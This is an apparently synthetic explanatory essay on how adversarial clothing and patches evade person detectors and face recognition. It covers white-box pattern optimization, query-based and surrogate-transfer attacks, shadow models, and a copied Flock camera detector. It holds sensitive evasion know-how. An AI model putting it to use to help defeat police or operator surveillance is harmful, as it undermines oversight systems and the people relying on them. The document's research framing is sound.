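# Evading surveillance systems without access to them: surrogate models, transfer and the operator's advantage

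## How camera software finds people and how patterns make it fail

An adversarial pattern is a printed or worn design computed to make camera software fail. Early research used digital images, where a small calculated change to the pixels can make a model return a wrong answer. Later research used eyeglass frames, cardboard signs and clothing. Shops now sell such clothing, and Digital Trends lists T-shirts from €35 and a knitted hoodie at €620. Whether the clothing works depends on the camera's software, which the wearer can seldom examine.

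The *evader* tries to keep camera software from detecting or identifying them. The *operator*, for instance a police force, a city or a shop, runs the cameras and holds the footage. The *vendor* builds and updates the software, and is often a separate company. A good face model needs millions of labelled photographs, so many companies and government agencies buy or license one, according to *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of tools against face recognition. Under British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), which governs a pilot on part of the rail network, the software's supplier sets the minimum image quality. The operator may therefore be unable to change the model after recording an evader's coat, and the vendor may never receive the footage.

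### From the camera to the alert

The *recognizer* is the whole chain of software that turns video into detections and identities. Suppose a woman crosses a station concourse under a camera. A *person detector* goes through each frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, so that forty boxes in forty frames become one person walking from the ticket gates to the stairs. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study of high-mounted cameras, describes this as the main arrangement in infrastructure surveillance, with detection feeding both tracking and behaviour analysis. If the detector never draws a box around her, the tracker can't follow her.

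To identify her, the software first uses a face detector to find her face, then crops and normalizes it. *Face recognition* proper starts with the feature extractor, a model that converts the crop into a list of numbers. It has been trained to produce similar lists for two photographs of one person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. The software then measures the distance between her list and every list in the *gallery*, the set of stored faces, and reports a match if the nearest one is close enough. Police documents call such a list a biometric template. According to the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the approved vocabulary for forces in England and Wales, each algorithm has its own templates, and a force that changes algorithm must generate new ones from the original photographs.

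In live police use the gallery is a watchlist, which British Transport Police expect to hold between several hundred and a few thousand entries. When the software finds a possible match, it raises an alert and shows both images to a trained member of staff, who decides whether to approach the person. *Police use of facial recognition*, the UK government's public guide, adds that the system blurs the faces of people who are not on the list and deletes their biometric data immediately. Staff can dismiss a false alert, but they can't catch a match the software misses, because it raises no alert.

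Not every recognition system includes every step. The steps in the British Transport Police policy begin with a face scan and don't mention a person detector. If the software doesn't use one, a coat that hides its wearer from person detectors would not affect it.

### Scores and thresholds

The detector gives each box a score, and the software discards any box that scores below a threshold someone has chosen. Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and, in an invented example, a man in a plain coat scores 0.84, a woman in a patterned coat scores 0.31 and a shop mannequin scores 0.35. The software reports the man and discards the other two boxes, so it misses the woman. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.30, the software reports the woman but also falsely reports the mannequin as a person. The pattern on her coat only has to lower her score below the threshold, and the operator can respond by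 lowering the threshold, but this allows more false detections.

Face recognition also has a threshold, which applies to the similarity between two faces. The College of Policing illustrates the two rates that depend on it. If ten people on the watchlist walk past and nine of them trigger a correct alert, the true recognition rate is 90%. If one passer-by in every 1,000 triggers an alert without being on the list, the false alert rate is 0.1%. At that false alert rate, officers in a station with 50,000 passengers a day would have fifty false alerts to check. A lower threshold would produce more, so an operator cannot simply lower it until nobody on the watchlist is missed.

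### Computing a pattern against a known model

The calculation is easiest to follow when the person making the pattern has *white-box access*, meaning they know the model's structure and weights (the numbers set during training). They make an adversarial pattern by adjusting the picture while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the pictures.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, did this against YOLOv2, a popular detector at the time, with a pattern on a board about 40 cm square that a person holds in front of the body. They started with random pixels. They ran the detector over photographs of pedestrians to find the boxes, pasted the current pattern onto each person, ran the detector again and took the highest remaining objectness score, which is the detector's estimate that a box contains any object.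 Because they had the detector's weights, they could calculate how to change each pixel to lower that score. They changed the pixels slightly in that direction and repeated the process many times.

A pattern that works in one photograph from one angle is of little use to someone who is walking. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had proposed the remedy, Expectation Over Transformation: lower the average score over a whole range of viewing conditions, so that a single design works across all of them. Thys and colleagues accordingly rotated the pattern by up to 20 degrees either way, changed its size, brightness and contrast at random and added noise. Huang and colleagues went further and rendered three-dimensional figures wearing the texture, in random poses and from varied camera positions, and also as continuous sequences of frames. Simplified,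 the problem for a person detector is

$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(x_i,\,t_i(\delta)\big)+\lambda R(\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the pattern, $x_i$ is one of $n$ pictures, $t_i$ is a random change of angle, size or lighting, and $s$ is the detector's score for the person once the pattern is in the picture. $R$ is a penalty with weight $\lambda$. Thys and colleagues penalized colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels.

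They also compared three optimization targets: the objectness score, the score for the class "person", and the product of the two. Optimizing the class score tended to make the detector classify the person as something else. One pattern made with the product looked like a teddy bear, a category in the detector's training data, and they judged such a pattern less likely to work on models that had never learned that category. The table gives the share of people the detector still found at a threshold of 0.4.

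| On the person | Still detected |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Pattern against the class score | 77.58% |
| Pattern against class and objectness together | 39.31% |
| Pattern against objectness | 26.46% |

The noise row matters because covering part of the torso with anything makes the detector miss some people, and the optimized design accounts for the further fall from 87% to 26%. These conditions favour the evader because the researchers pasted the patterns into photographs digitally and tested them on the same detector they had used to compute them. The 100% is true by construction because that detector also supplied the boxes. The researchers also filmed a printed version and found that it generally worked if the holder kept it in the right position, but they reported no count.

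Later work has measured printed patterns more closely. In physical tests by Huang and colleagues, the mean confidence for a wearer fell from 84.30% to 39.38%. That average is just below a detection threshold of 0.40 but well above one of 0.30, and it doesn't show how many individual frames fall on either side. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test to objects in general: the score must drop by at least 0.25 and end no higher than 0.10. The test uses the plain image because a pattern can do well on average over simulated conditions and still fail in the view the camera delivers. An *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the model fails as intended, therefore means little unless the reader knows how the study defined failure.

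### Hiding, escaping identification and passing for someone else

An evader can target different steps of the process. If the detector misses the evader, the software draws no box and the later steps receive no input. In what researchers call dodging, the software still detects the evader, but their list of numbers is so far from their own stored record that the software reports no match. Impersonation, or passing for someone else, requires the list to be close to another person's record.

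Impersonation should be harder than dodging in face recognition, because an impersonator has to hit a small region around a particular record, while a dodger can land anywhere outside the threshold around their own. Impersonation can also backfire against a police watchlist, since resembling another listed person raises an alert and prompts an officer to compare the photographs. It makes more sense where a match unlocks a door. The best-known early demonstration, printed eyeglass frames by Sharif and colleagues in 2016, could serve either purpose, according to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026).

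Success at one aim does not imply success at the others. For the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reviewer wore glasses that block, absorb or reflect infrared light. A consumer security camera still sent its "human detected" alert, but the face unlock on the reviewer's phone stopped working. The test covered only one wearer and a couple of devices, but the results are consistent with the chain, because the glasses interfered with the reading of the face and left the outline of the body unchanged.

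### Evasion at the camera and altered photographs

All of these aims apply when someone walks past a camera. Other tools alter photographs before their owner posts them online, in the hope that a face recognition system will later train on them and learn the wrong features. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the first approach *evasion*, which takes place once the model is in use, and the second *poisoning*, which takes place during training.

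Poisoning and evasion differ in which side can adapt last. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) examined Fawkes, an academic photo-altering tool with more than 500,000 downloads. Once a company has copied an altered photograph, the owner cannot revise it, and the company can wait for a better model. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and was ineffective against a face model released in March 2021. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that evasion favours the evader, because the operator must commit to a defence and the evader can then adapt to it.

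That concession is correct but limited, because adapting requires information. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues observe that users of photo-altering tools cannot tell whether the alteration worked, because they have no access to the trained model. Most people who walk past a camera are in the same position. Police can also search stills from stored footage against a database later, using whatever software they have by then, and an evader can no more change the coat in that footage than a photograph already posted online. Camera images can also become part of the data a system relies on. Wenger and colleagues cite US border authorities, who add pictures of foreign travellers taken at entry points to a larger government gallery.

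### The argument for the operator's advantage

From this one can build a case that the operator should win in the long run. It has four steps.

1. Evaders rarely have *query access*, the ability to submit inputs to the *target model* (the one they want to defeat) and see its answers. Someone who passes a police camera undisturbed cannot tell whether the pattern worked or whether they were never on the watchlist. Operators can run the experiment themselves: the College of Policing describes placing police staff on a special watchlist and sending them through the crowd to measure how often the system recognizes them.
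2. Operators see every garment that evaders wear in front of their cameras and can train on the footage.
3. The evader's main substitute for access is *transfer*. They compute the pattern against a *surrogate model*, one they can inspect, and rely on it to have the same effect on the target.
4. The balance between the two sides therefore depends on how well transfer works in practice.

The claim about training on footage is the most open to challenge. It assumes that the operator keeps the video, notices the garment and can get the vendor to act on it. The deletion rule in the UK guide and the split between operator and vendor both make this less likely. Wenger and colleagues also found that tools against face recognition generally assume an operator who works at scale and is not looking for one particular person. Such an operator may never study an individual garment.

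Transfer sometimes happens. In the Mozilla Foundation's review, garments from two makers kept the wearer from triggering the consumer camera's alert, but a model that estimates body pose from webcam images still detected the wearer. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, doubts that buyers should rely on such results even after proper testing, because they may not hold after a software update.

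## How much access an evader has to a deployed recognizer

The case for the operator's advantage starts from the claim that evaders rarely have query access. This is plausible for someone in a €35 T-shirt who walks past a police camera, less so for a university laboratory, and even less so for a foreign intelligence service. Testing the claim first requires distinguishing the kinds of access between full knowledge and none.

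### Four levels of access

Let $s(x)$ be the target model's score for an input $x$ (either a detector's confidence or the similarity between a face and a gallery record), and let $\tau$ be the operator's threshold.

| Level | What the evader learns |
|---|---|
| White-box access | The model's structure and weights, and so $s(x)$ for any input and the effect of every pixel on it |
| Scores returned | The number $s(x)$ for each input they submit |
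| Decisions only | Whether $s(x)\ge\tau$ for each input they submit |
| No queries | Nothing |

Researchers use "black-box" for every level of access below the first. The term covers both a paying customer who repeatedly reads the system's scores and a pedestrian who learns nothing from it, so it is a poor guide to how hard evasion is.

Even white-box access doesn't reveal the threshold, which the operator sets separately from the weights. Someone who has the weights can calculate that a coat lowers their score to 0.31, but not whether that is below the threshold, which could be, for example, 0.30 or 0.40.

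When scores come back but the weights stay hidden, the evader can estimate what white-box access would have let them calculate. They make several copies of the current pattern, add a slightly different random change to each, submit them all and compare the scores. If the copies with a darker left edge tend to score lower, the next version gets a darker left edge. One common form of this method, natural evolution strategies, is in simplified notation

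$$\delta_{\text{new}}=\delta-\frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}s\big(x,\;\delta+\sigma\epsilon_j\big)\,\epsilon_j$$

where $\delta$ is the pattern, $\epsilon_j$ is a random change, $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes, $M$ is the number of copies and $\eta$ is the length of the step. Every step costs $M$ queries.

An evader who sees only decisions can't use small changes in the score as a guide. A drop from 0.84 to 0.82 would show that a change had helped, but at a threshold of 0.40 both scores produce the same answer, "person". Attacks at this level therefore usually start with an input that already gets the wanted answer. An evader might begin with a picture in which a sheet of cardboard hides them completely, then uncover themselves bit by bit and undo any change that makes the recognizer detect them again.

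When an interface returns only its top answer and that answer's score, the score seems, for now, to give an attacker little beyond what the label already gives, which is less than one would expect. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) allowed each attack up to 100,000 queries to make an image classifier (a model that assigns one label to a whole picture) give a chosen wrong label. An attack that used only the label mostly beat the two that used both the label and the score. They had found only one earlier attack designed for this kind of interface. They suspect the reason is partly a lack of attention and partly a technical difficulty, since methods from better-studied settings do not adapt to it easily.

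### What the evader brings along

Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what each assumed the attacker had. Two of their four dimensions are whether the attacker can query the target at all and how detailed its output is. The other two are the quality and quantity of the attacker's auxiliary data, meaning pictures the attacker already holds. Quality is how closely those pictures resemble the target's training data, and quantity is whether there are enough of them to train a useful model.

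Their definition of query access requires that the attacker be able to query the target before submitting the final input. Their example of someone who can't is a malware author who has one chance to get a file past a scanner they have never used. A person walking past a police camera is in a similar position, except that they may walk past again tomorrow. But each attempt takes place in front of the real system, which recognizes them if the attempt fails.

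Evaders have better access to data. Photographs of streets and pedestrians are plentiful, and anyone can download detectors trained on them. For face recognition, evaders can take as many pictures of their own face as they like. They lack the operator's own footage, with its particular camera height, lens and lighting, and they don't know which photograph of them, if any, is in the gallery. Suya and colleagues illustrate this shortage with face recognition, where an attacker may have a few pictures taken under the same conditions as the target model's training data but will struggle to get many.

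A typical evader therefore has a lot of data that only partly resembles the target's training data. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most relevant situation in practice, but none of the 164 attacks in their survey was designed for it. Most of the attacks that work without queries assume a surrogate trained on data like the target's, and the survey cites evidence that success falls markedly when the data differ. The survey stops in 2023 and excludes detectors and face recognition, but it still gives reason to be careful with high success rates from experiments that trained the surrogate and the target on the same images.

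### How many queries an attack needs

Suya and colleagues report that many attacks on image classifiers that return all their scores need fewer than 100 queries to produce some wrong answer, a goal that resembles dodging. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that producing a specific wrong answer, the counterpart of impersonation, takes 10,000 to 50,000 queries when the classifier returns only labels.

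MohajerAnsari and colleagues also give a recent count for detectors. Their patch attack uses only the detector's scores and chooses the patch's position, size and colours for one photograph at a time. Under their strict test, an attack succeeded if the final score was 0.10 or lower. Their paper gives two different medians for the count in what appears to be the same experiment.

| Detector | Success | Median queries, main results | Median queries, comparison of patch sizes |
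|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 1,079 | 49 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 177 | 8 |
| YOLOS | 59.1% | 290 | 290 |

In the first two pairs, the smaller figure may count search steps and the larger one detector queries. The numbers fit if the search makes one query at the start and 22 at each step, since 49 steps then take 1,079 queries and 8 steps take 177. A version with a fixed patch size also fits, with 6 steps and 133 queries. For YOLOS the same number appears twice, and it could count either steps or queries.

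The difference matters because the paper uses the figure of 49 queries to claim an improvement of more than three orders of magnitude over a 2023 attack that needed about 110,000. With 1,079 queries, the improvement is roughly a factor of 100. The comparison is also uneven because the older attack produced a single patch meant to work on every picture, while the new one computes a fresh patch for each. An evader's coat has to work in every frame the camera takes, so the number of queries needed would be closer to 110,000.

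These query counts can shrink if the evader starts from a good surrogate. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* used a pattern computed on a surrogate as the starting point for a label-only attack on an image classifier. The average fell from 10,522 queries to 2,350, and half of the test pictures needed no more than 12. So a minority of the pictures took most of the queries, and for the easier half, the surrogate's pattern needed little further change.

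### When each query is a printed garment

All of these are counts of digital pictures, which a computer can submit by the thousand. An evader who had to print each one would need 22 coats for a single step of the method above. The coats would differ only by slight random changes, and a colour shift in printing or a passing cloud could easily move the score more than those changes do. Filming one coat for an hour would not help much, because all the footage would show the same pattern and the search needs results for thousands of different ones.

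Researchers search for a design on a computer and make the physical object at the end. Niu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* for the near-infrared images that many cameras record after dark. They divided a three-dimensional human figure into 31 parts, fixed the head, hands and feet as dark, and let a search choose light or dark for each of the other 26, which leaves about 67 million possible suits. In each round they rendered candidate suits in random poses and from random camera positions, ran the detector on the pictures, and kept and recombined the designs that gave the lowest confidence. They made the suit after the search was finished.

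Niu and colleagues call this a black-box attack because they used neither the detector's weights nor its structure. But they could submit as many pictures as they liked to the detector, which was pre-trained. An evader facing an operator's camera can't do that. The result therefore shows that an evader with unlimited scores from a detector can do without its weights, but not that someone could design a suit by querying a deployed system.

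MohajerAnsari and colleagues also optimized a patch for a bottle entirely in simulation, then printed it and photographed it under four conditions. YOLOv5 classified the bottle as a chair in one and a television in another. With two bottles that the patch had not been made for, it still detected a bottle, with confidence 0.41 and 0.81, but put the box in the wrong place. Those last two would count as failures by the strict test they applied to digital images.

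### A walker whose only feedback is being stopped

Consider a man who believes he is on a police watchlist. He owns one patterned scarf, walks past the same live face recognition camera on his way to and from work, and gets feedback only if an officer approaches him. Most recognitions won't lead to that, because staff may dismiss the alert or be busy with someone else. Suppose one in twenty produces a reaction he can see.

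If the camera recognizes him every time, the chance of a single uneventful pass is 0.95, and the chance of $n$ in a row is $0.95^n$. This is 5.1% for 58 passes and 4.9% for 59. He therefore needs 59 uneventful passes in a row, about six weeks of commuting, before he can reject "I am recognized every time" at the usual 95% level.

That conclusion is weak, because the camera could still be recognizing him on most days. More useful claims take longer to establish. If $p$ is the share of passes on which the camera recognizes him, the chance of $n$ uneventful passes is $(1-0.05p)^n$.

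| What he wants to rule out | Uneventful passes needed |
|---|---|
| Recognized every time | 59 |
| Recognized at least half the time | 119 |
| Recognized at least one time in ten | 598 |

If the scarf halves the recognition rate, he still has only about a 22% chance of making 59 passes without a reaction. More likely, an officer will stop him within those six weeks, and he will wrongly conclude that the scarf is useless.

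This assumes he knows the reaction rate is 5%. At 20%, he would need 14 passes to reject the first claim, and at 1% he would need 299. He can't measure the rate without walking past in plain clothes and waiting for officers to stop him, which is what he wants to avoid. If he isn't on the watchlist, every pass will be uneventful whatever he wears. An officer might also approach him because the scarf looks odd. Finally, 59 passes at the same hour, in similar light, are not independent trials.

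The 59 passes also test only one pattern. If he wanted to improve the scarf by trial and error, each query would take another 59. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, 12 queries sufficed for the easy half of the pictures, but even that many would take him 708 passes, well over a year of commuting. The 1,079 queries that MohajerAnsari and colleagues needed for a patch on a single photograph would take more than a century, and the vendor would presumably update the software in that time.

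He is still better off than someone trying to avoid a person detector. Detecting a pedestrian triggers no alert and sends no officer, so the evader has no reaction to count. The no-query setting is therefore usually accurate for person detection in public places.

### A vendor's public interface

Some vendors sell recognition over the internet, where a customer uploads pictures and gets answers back. Sharif and colleagues queried one such service, the face recognition system Face++, in the same 2016 work in which they designed printed eyeglass frames.

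The interface to a commercial recognition service gives an evader answers from a real product, but in varying detail. Suya and colleagues note that a face service may return only "match" or "no match". Google's image-labelling service has tens of thousands of labels, so its interface returns scores only for the likeliest, and Clarifai's models return at most 200. Providers also charge for queries, limit how many a customer can make in a given period, and may become suspicious of a customer who uploads a thousand almost identical faces.

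A vendor's online recognizer is only a loose guide to the one behind a police camera. The online version may be newer, because a police force that changes algorithms must regenerate all its templates and so has reason to delay. Customers who compare their own photographs also use their own gallery, and either choose a threshold or accept the vendor's default. They can learn that a pair of glasses lowers the similarity between two pictures of themselves from, say, 0.80 to 0.55. Whether 0.55 would raise an alert at a railway station depends on the threshold and stored photograph used there, which they can't see through the interface. A vendor that sells only to governments may offer no public interface.

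### A camera of the same make

An evader who buys the same camera can test a printed garment by walking up and down a corridor in it, under real light, and checking the recognizer's output for every frame without anyone watching. The wearer in the Mozilla Foundation's review did something similar with a consumer security camera.

Suya and colleagues write that the clearest case of unlimited queries is a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware, but in a protected part of the processor that keeps its weights secret. A well-encrypted camera that runs its own person detector comes close to this. Its owner can get as many decisions as they like, and sometimes scores, but not the weights.

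A camera the evader buys may run the same software version as the city's if both receive the same updates, although a retail model and the model a city installs can have little in common beyond the brand. The owner can test a pattern at every sensitivity setting, but the tests don't reveal which setting the city uses. The bought camera's gallery is empty until the owner fills it. If the operator sends the video elsewhere for recognition, the bought camera reproduces only the lens and the first processing steps.

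### A shadow model trained on the target's answers

An evader who can get some of the target's outputs can submit many pictures to it, record what it returns, and train a second model on those pairs until it gives similar outputs. This *shadow model* is a surrogate fitted to one target. The evader has white-box access to it and can compute any number of patterns without querying the target again.

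Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, tested adversarial patches in a mock-up of a shop without staff, where cameras recognize what customers take. They computed patches that hide a product, make it look like a different one, or make the software report a product that isn't there. Without access to the model, the attacks had limited success, and shadow attacks made them more successful. The objects were snacks and fruit, and the researchers assumed that the attacker knew their shape and colour, which a shopper can see on the shelf. A person's outline changes with every step, so these results don't give a success rate for pedestrians.

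Customers in the shop also see some of the recognizer's output on their bills, whereas people passing a watchlist camera on the street see none. A customer who takes a bag of crisps and is billed for chocolate learns how the recognizer classified the crisps. Over enough visits, an evader could collect a modest training set for a shadow model. The bills reflect the software version and threshold the operator actually uses, so the shadow model would go out of date if the operator updated the software. Shadow models can therefore extend an evader's access to a recognizer, but only if the evader has some access to begin with.

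### Software from a real device

In September 2026, 404 Media and Wired published a joint investigation of data copied from a camera made by the US company Flock Safety. Flock's cameras photograph passing vehicles, and police can search the records, often across many agencies. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reports that software on the camera detects people as well as vehicles, number plates and bicycles, and records each person's position in the picture with a confidence score. According to Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera*, Wired ran the recovered detection models on test footage, and the models detected the person in an ordinary selfie.

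For an evader who wants to avoid a person detector, a copy of the camera's files gives the most complete access of any route. Anyone who can run a recovered model can submit unlimited pictures and read the scores, and the files must contain the weights in some form, so the access is close to white-box. Flock had described its devices as protected by encryption, and much of the most sensitive storage did stay encrypted and unreadable, so the copy does not show everything the camera does.

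The camera selects and crops useful frames and sends them over the mobile phone network. Flock's servers then appear to read the plates and identify each vehicle's colour, make and model, though Cox writes "presumably" and TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) is similarly tentative. Someone with the device's software therefore has a detector, but not the steps that turn a detection into a record police can search. The investigators found no evidence of active face recognition.

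Searches for people add to that gap. 404 Media has reported that police can use some Flock cameras to look for a person by description, such as someone in an orange vest and a construction hat, sometimes across many hundreds of cameras. A search that wide calls for a central system. A coat that defeats the detector on one device has been tested against only the first step, and the copied software can't show whether later steps would find the wearer anyway.

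The data also come from a camera that filmed a road, so they provide very little evidence of how the same detector would perform on pedestrians. TechSpot reports that logs covering about 21 days recorded some 1.6 million images of 50,200 vehicles. When investigators tested the recovered video clips, they found people in only 11, all of them on motorcycles. An evader would have to supply pictures of pedestrians, and a detector that finds a face in a selfie may behave differently with someone thirty metres away.

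Of the three questions, copying the device best answers the one about version, at least on the day of the copy. One of the roughly 20 apps on the device handles updates, according to Blaze Media's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026), so the copy can become outdated without the evader noticing. The software records a confidence score for each person, and the copy may include a threshold for discarding weak detections, but the servers could apply a different one. The gallery question doesn't arise for a device with no sign of face recognition.

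The logs also record more than 27,000 attempts to save full-resolution images that failed because the storage was full, along with tens of thousands of related errors, crashes and reboots. A deployed camera can miss someone in a plain coat. An uneventful pass is therefore even weaker evidence that the scarf's pattern works than the 59-pass calculation suggests, because that calculation assumes the camera never fails on its own.

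Access can also come from an operator's or vendor's mistake. In another report, 404 Media described Flock cameras whose live video was open to the internet. Reporters watched one of them zoom in on a man on rollerblades and follow him along a path in Brookhaven, Georgia. While the video was exposed, a wearer could have had a friend watch online to see whether the camera followed them. This would have given them decisions-only access to the deployed system, with the version and settings actually in use, but no evader could have planned on it.

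### For whom "rarely" holds

A lone protester has almost no access to a deployed recognizer. They can learn about it only from how its operators react, which takes weeks for a single pattern and tells them nothing about a person detector. They can buy a consumer camera or download a detector as a surrogate, but they can't find out how closely either resembles the target.

Protesters do not have to do this work themselves, however, because one capable person with a copied detector can compute a pattern for thousands of wearers. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) describes the security researcher Bill Swearingen, whose noRecognition project designs patterns for clothing and car wraps. Wearers benefit from the designer's access but cannot check it. They must rely on the designer to tell them which model and version the pattern was tested on, and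 whether that test is still relevant.

A funded researcher can get white-box access to public models, pay for a commercial interface, buy hardware, and run tests with printed garments and many volunteers. Access to a particular operator's installation, with its threshold and gallery, is still rare unless the operator cooperates. Cooperation is possible, since police already put their own staff on a special watchlist and send them past the cameras, and a researcher invited to such a trial could see the score for every pass. Published work can obscure the difference between these kinds of access, because "black-box" often means that the researchers chose not to look inside a model on their own computer.

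The assumption that an evader has no access to the recognizer is weakest for a state that wants its officers to pass another state's cameras. Many government agencies license face recognition from commercial vendors, so an intelligence service may be able to license the same product. It could then fill a gallery with its own officers, send them past a test camera thousands of times and measure how often a disguise works at every threshold. If the disguise works at all of them, the service doesn't need to know which one the other side uses. It still can't see the foreign gallery, but an officer who has entered the country before can assume that it holds the photograph taken at the border. If the vendor sells only to its own government, the service can't run these tests and lacks the same information as the protester, despite having better engineers.

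## Why a pattern made against one model can work against another

An evader who can't see the target model's outputs has to rely on transfer. Transfer occurs because models that learn the same task tend to respond to the same parts of a picture, so a change that lowers one model's score often lowers another's. The effect is usually weaker on the second model, and how much weaker depends on how similar the two models are and how large a change the evader can make.

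### The first experiments

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), using networks that read handwritten digits. They computed tiny changes that made one network misread every image, then gave the altered images to two other networks. One had different layer sizes but was trained on the same 30,000 images, and the other had the same layer sizes but was trained on a separate 30,000. The table gives the share of images each network misread. The sizes of the changes are standard deviations on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

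| Change to the images | Different layers, same training images | Same layers, different training images |
|---|---|---|
| Computed, size 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Computed, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

A modest increase in the size of the change had a disproportionately large effect, while random noise of the same size did almost nothing. Transfer also fell more when the models had different training images than when they had different layers. This is a disadvantage for an evader, who can find out a vendor's type of model more easily than which images it was trained on.

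Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tried other kinds of model on the same digits, including decision trees, which sort a picture by a series of yes-or-no tests. Decision trees misread between 47.20% and 89.29% of the altered images, depending on which kind of model the researchers used to compute the changes. A neural network misread between 0.82% and 38.27%. The researchers also made commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of altered inputs, but they first trained their surrogate, a shadow model, on the answers to 800 queries, so the result does not apply to the no-query setting. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of this research, notes that an attacker who trains a surrogate on their own data instead "relies somewhat on luck".

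*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu et al., 2016) reports the early result closest to an evader's position. Liu and colleagues used public image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, to alter photographs so that they would be labelled as a chosen wrong object. They then uploaded the photographs to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without having used its answers to build the attack. They knew neither its model nor its training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's.

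With one surrogate, 57% of the images received labels unrelated to the real object, and 2% received labels close to the chosen wrong object. With four surrogates at once, the figures were 76% and 18%. The researchers judged closeness by eye, on 100 images per method, but the gap between the two kinds of success is large. As with dodging and impersonation, making an unknown model wrong is much easier than choosing which mistake it makes.

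### The linear case

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived how much of an attack should survive the move to another model. The simplest version uses two models that each multiply every pixel value by a weight and add up the results. Let $w_1$ be the surrogate's list of weights and $w_2$ the target's. The evader may change the picture by a step $\delta$ of length $e$, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The step that lowers the surrogate's score most runs directly against its weights:

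$$\delta=-e\,\frac{w_1}{|w_1|}$$

The target multiplies the same step by its own weights, so its score changes by

$$w_2\cdot\delta=-e\,\frac{w_1\cdot w_2}{|w_1|}=-e\,|w_2|\cos(w_1,w_2)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two models weigh the pixels in the same proportions and 0 if their weights are unrelated. An evader with white-box access would step against $w_2$ and lower the score by $e|w_2|$. A transferred step of the same length achieves a fraction of that drop equal to the cosine. At a cosine of 0.3, the step must be about 3.3 times as long ($1/0.3$) to achieve the same drop.

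The man in the plain coat from the earlier example has a score of 0.84, and the threshold is 0.40. Suppose a pattern computed on the target model is just strong enough to lower his score to 0.40, a drop of 0.44. A pattern of the same size computed on a surrogate with a cosine of 0.3 lowers his score by only 0.13, to 0.71, so the software still reports him.

Over small changes to the input, a neural network behaves almost linearly, so its gradient, which lists how much the score changes with each pixel, can take the place of the weights. In the formula, transfer depends on $|w_2|$, the target's sensitivity to any change, and on the alignment between the two models, measured by the cosine. Demontis and colleagues added a third factor, the surrogate's variability, which is how much its loss (the error measure that the attack tries to increase) shifts when the surrogate is retrained on a fresh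 sample of the same data. A pattern computed on a highly variable surrogate may exploit a quirk of that one training run that the target doesn't share.

They tested all three on images of the digits 8 and 9, training the target on 5,900 images and the surrogate on 5,900 others, and made no queries to the target. Within each type of model, the smoother versions were less sensitive and failed less often under direct attack. Transfer came closer to the white-box result when alignment was better. Patterns made on smoother surrogates also transferred better on average, even when the surrogate was trained on only a fifth of its images. Tests on Android malware gave largely similar results. They used face images only in poisoning experiments, so the paper provides no evidence about evading face recognition.

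An evader can act on only part of this. They can choose a smooth surrogate. Its main drawback is that it requires larger changes, but these matter less on a coat than in a photograph that has to look untouched. They can't measure the alignment without the target's gradient, and the vendor determines the target's sensitivity.

### Models that disagree on direction and share mistakes

The cosine of 0.3 is an assumption. Liu and colleagues measured the cosine for every pair of five ImageNet classifiers and found values between 0.01 and 0.04. By the linear formula, patterns would need to be 25 to 100 times as large to work on another model, which would make transfer close to useless.

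Attacks made against one model worked better against others when the changes to the images were larger. Very faint changes, typically about 1.2 to 1.6 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, made the other models fail on at most 16% of the images. Changes about 15 to 19 times as large made them fail on 61% to 95%. Random noise of similar size made them fail on 14% to 33%, so noise explains some of the transfer but not most of it.

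Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that models share adversarial examples because they behave in a largely linear way. Liu and colleagues found that this linear account did not explain transfer between their larger models. When they plotted where each model stopped giving the right label for one photograph, the outlines of those regions matched well, even though the gradients did not. The gradient gives only the steepest direction at the original photograph, so two models can have different gradients there and still have the edge of the correct region in roughly the same place. A longer step therefore works better than the similarity of the gradients predicts.

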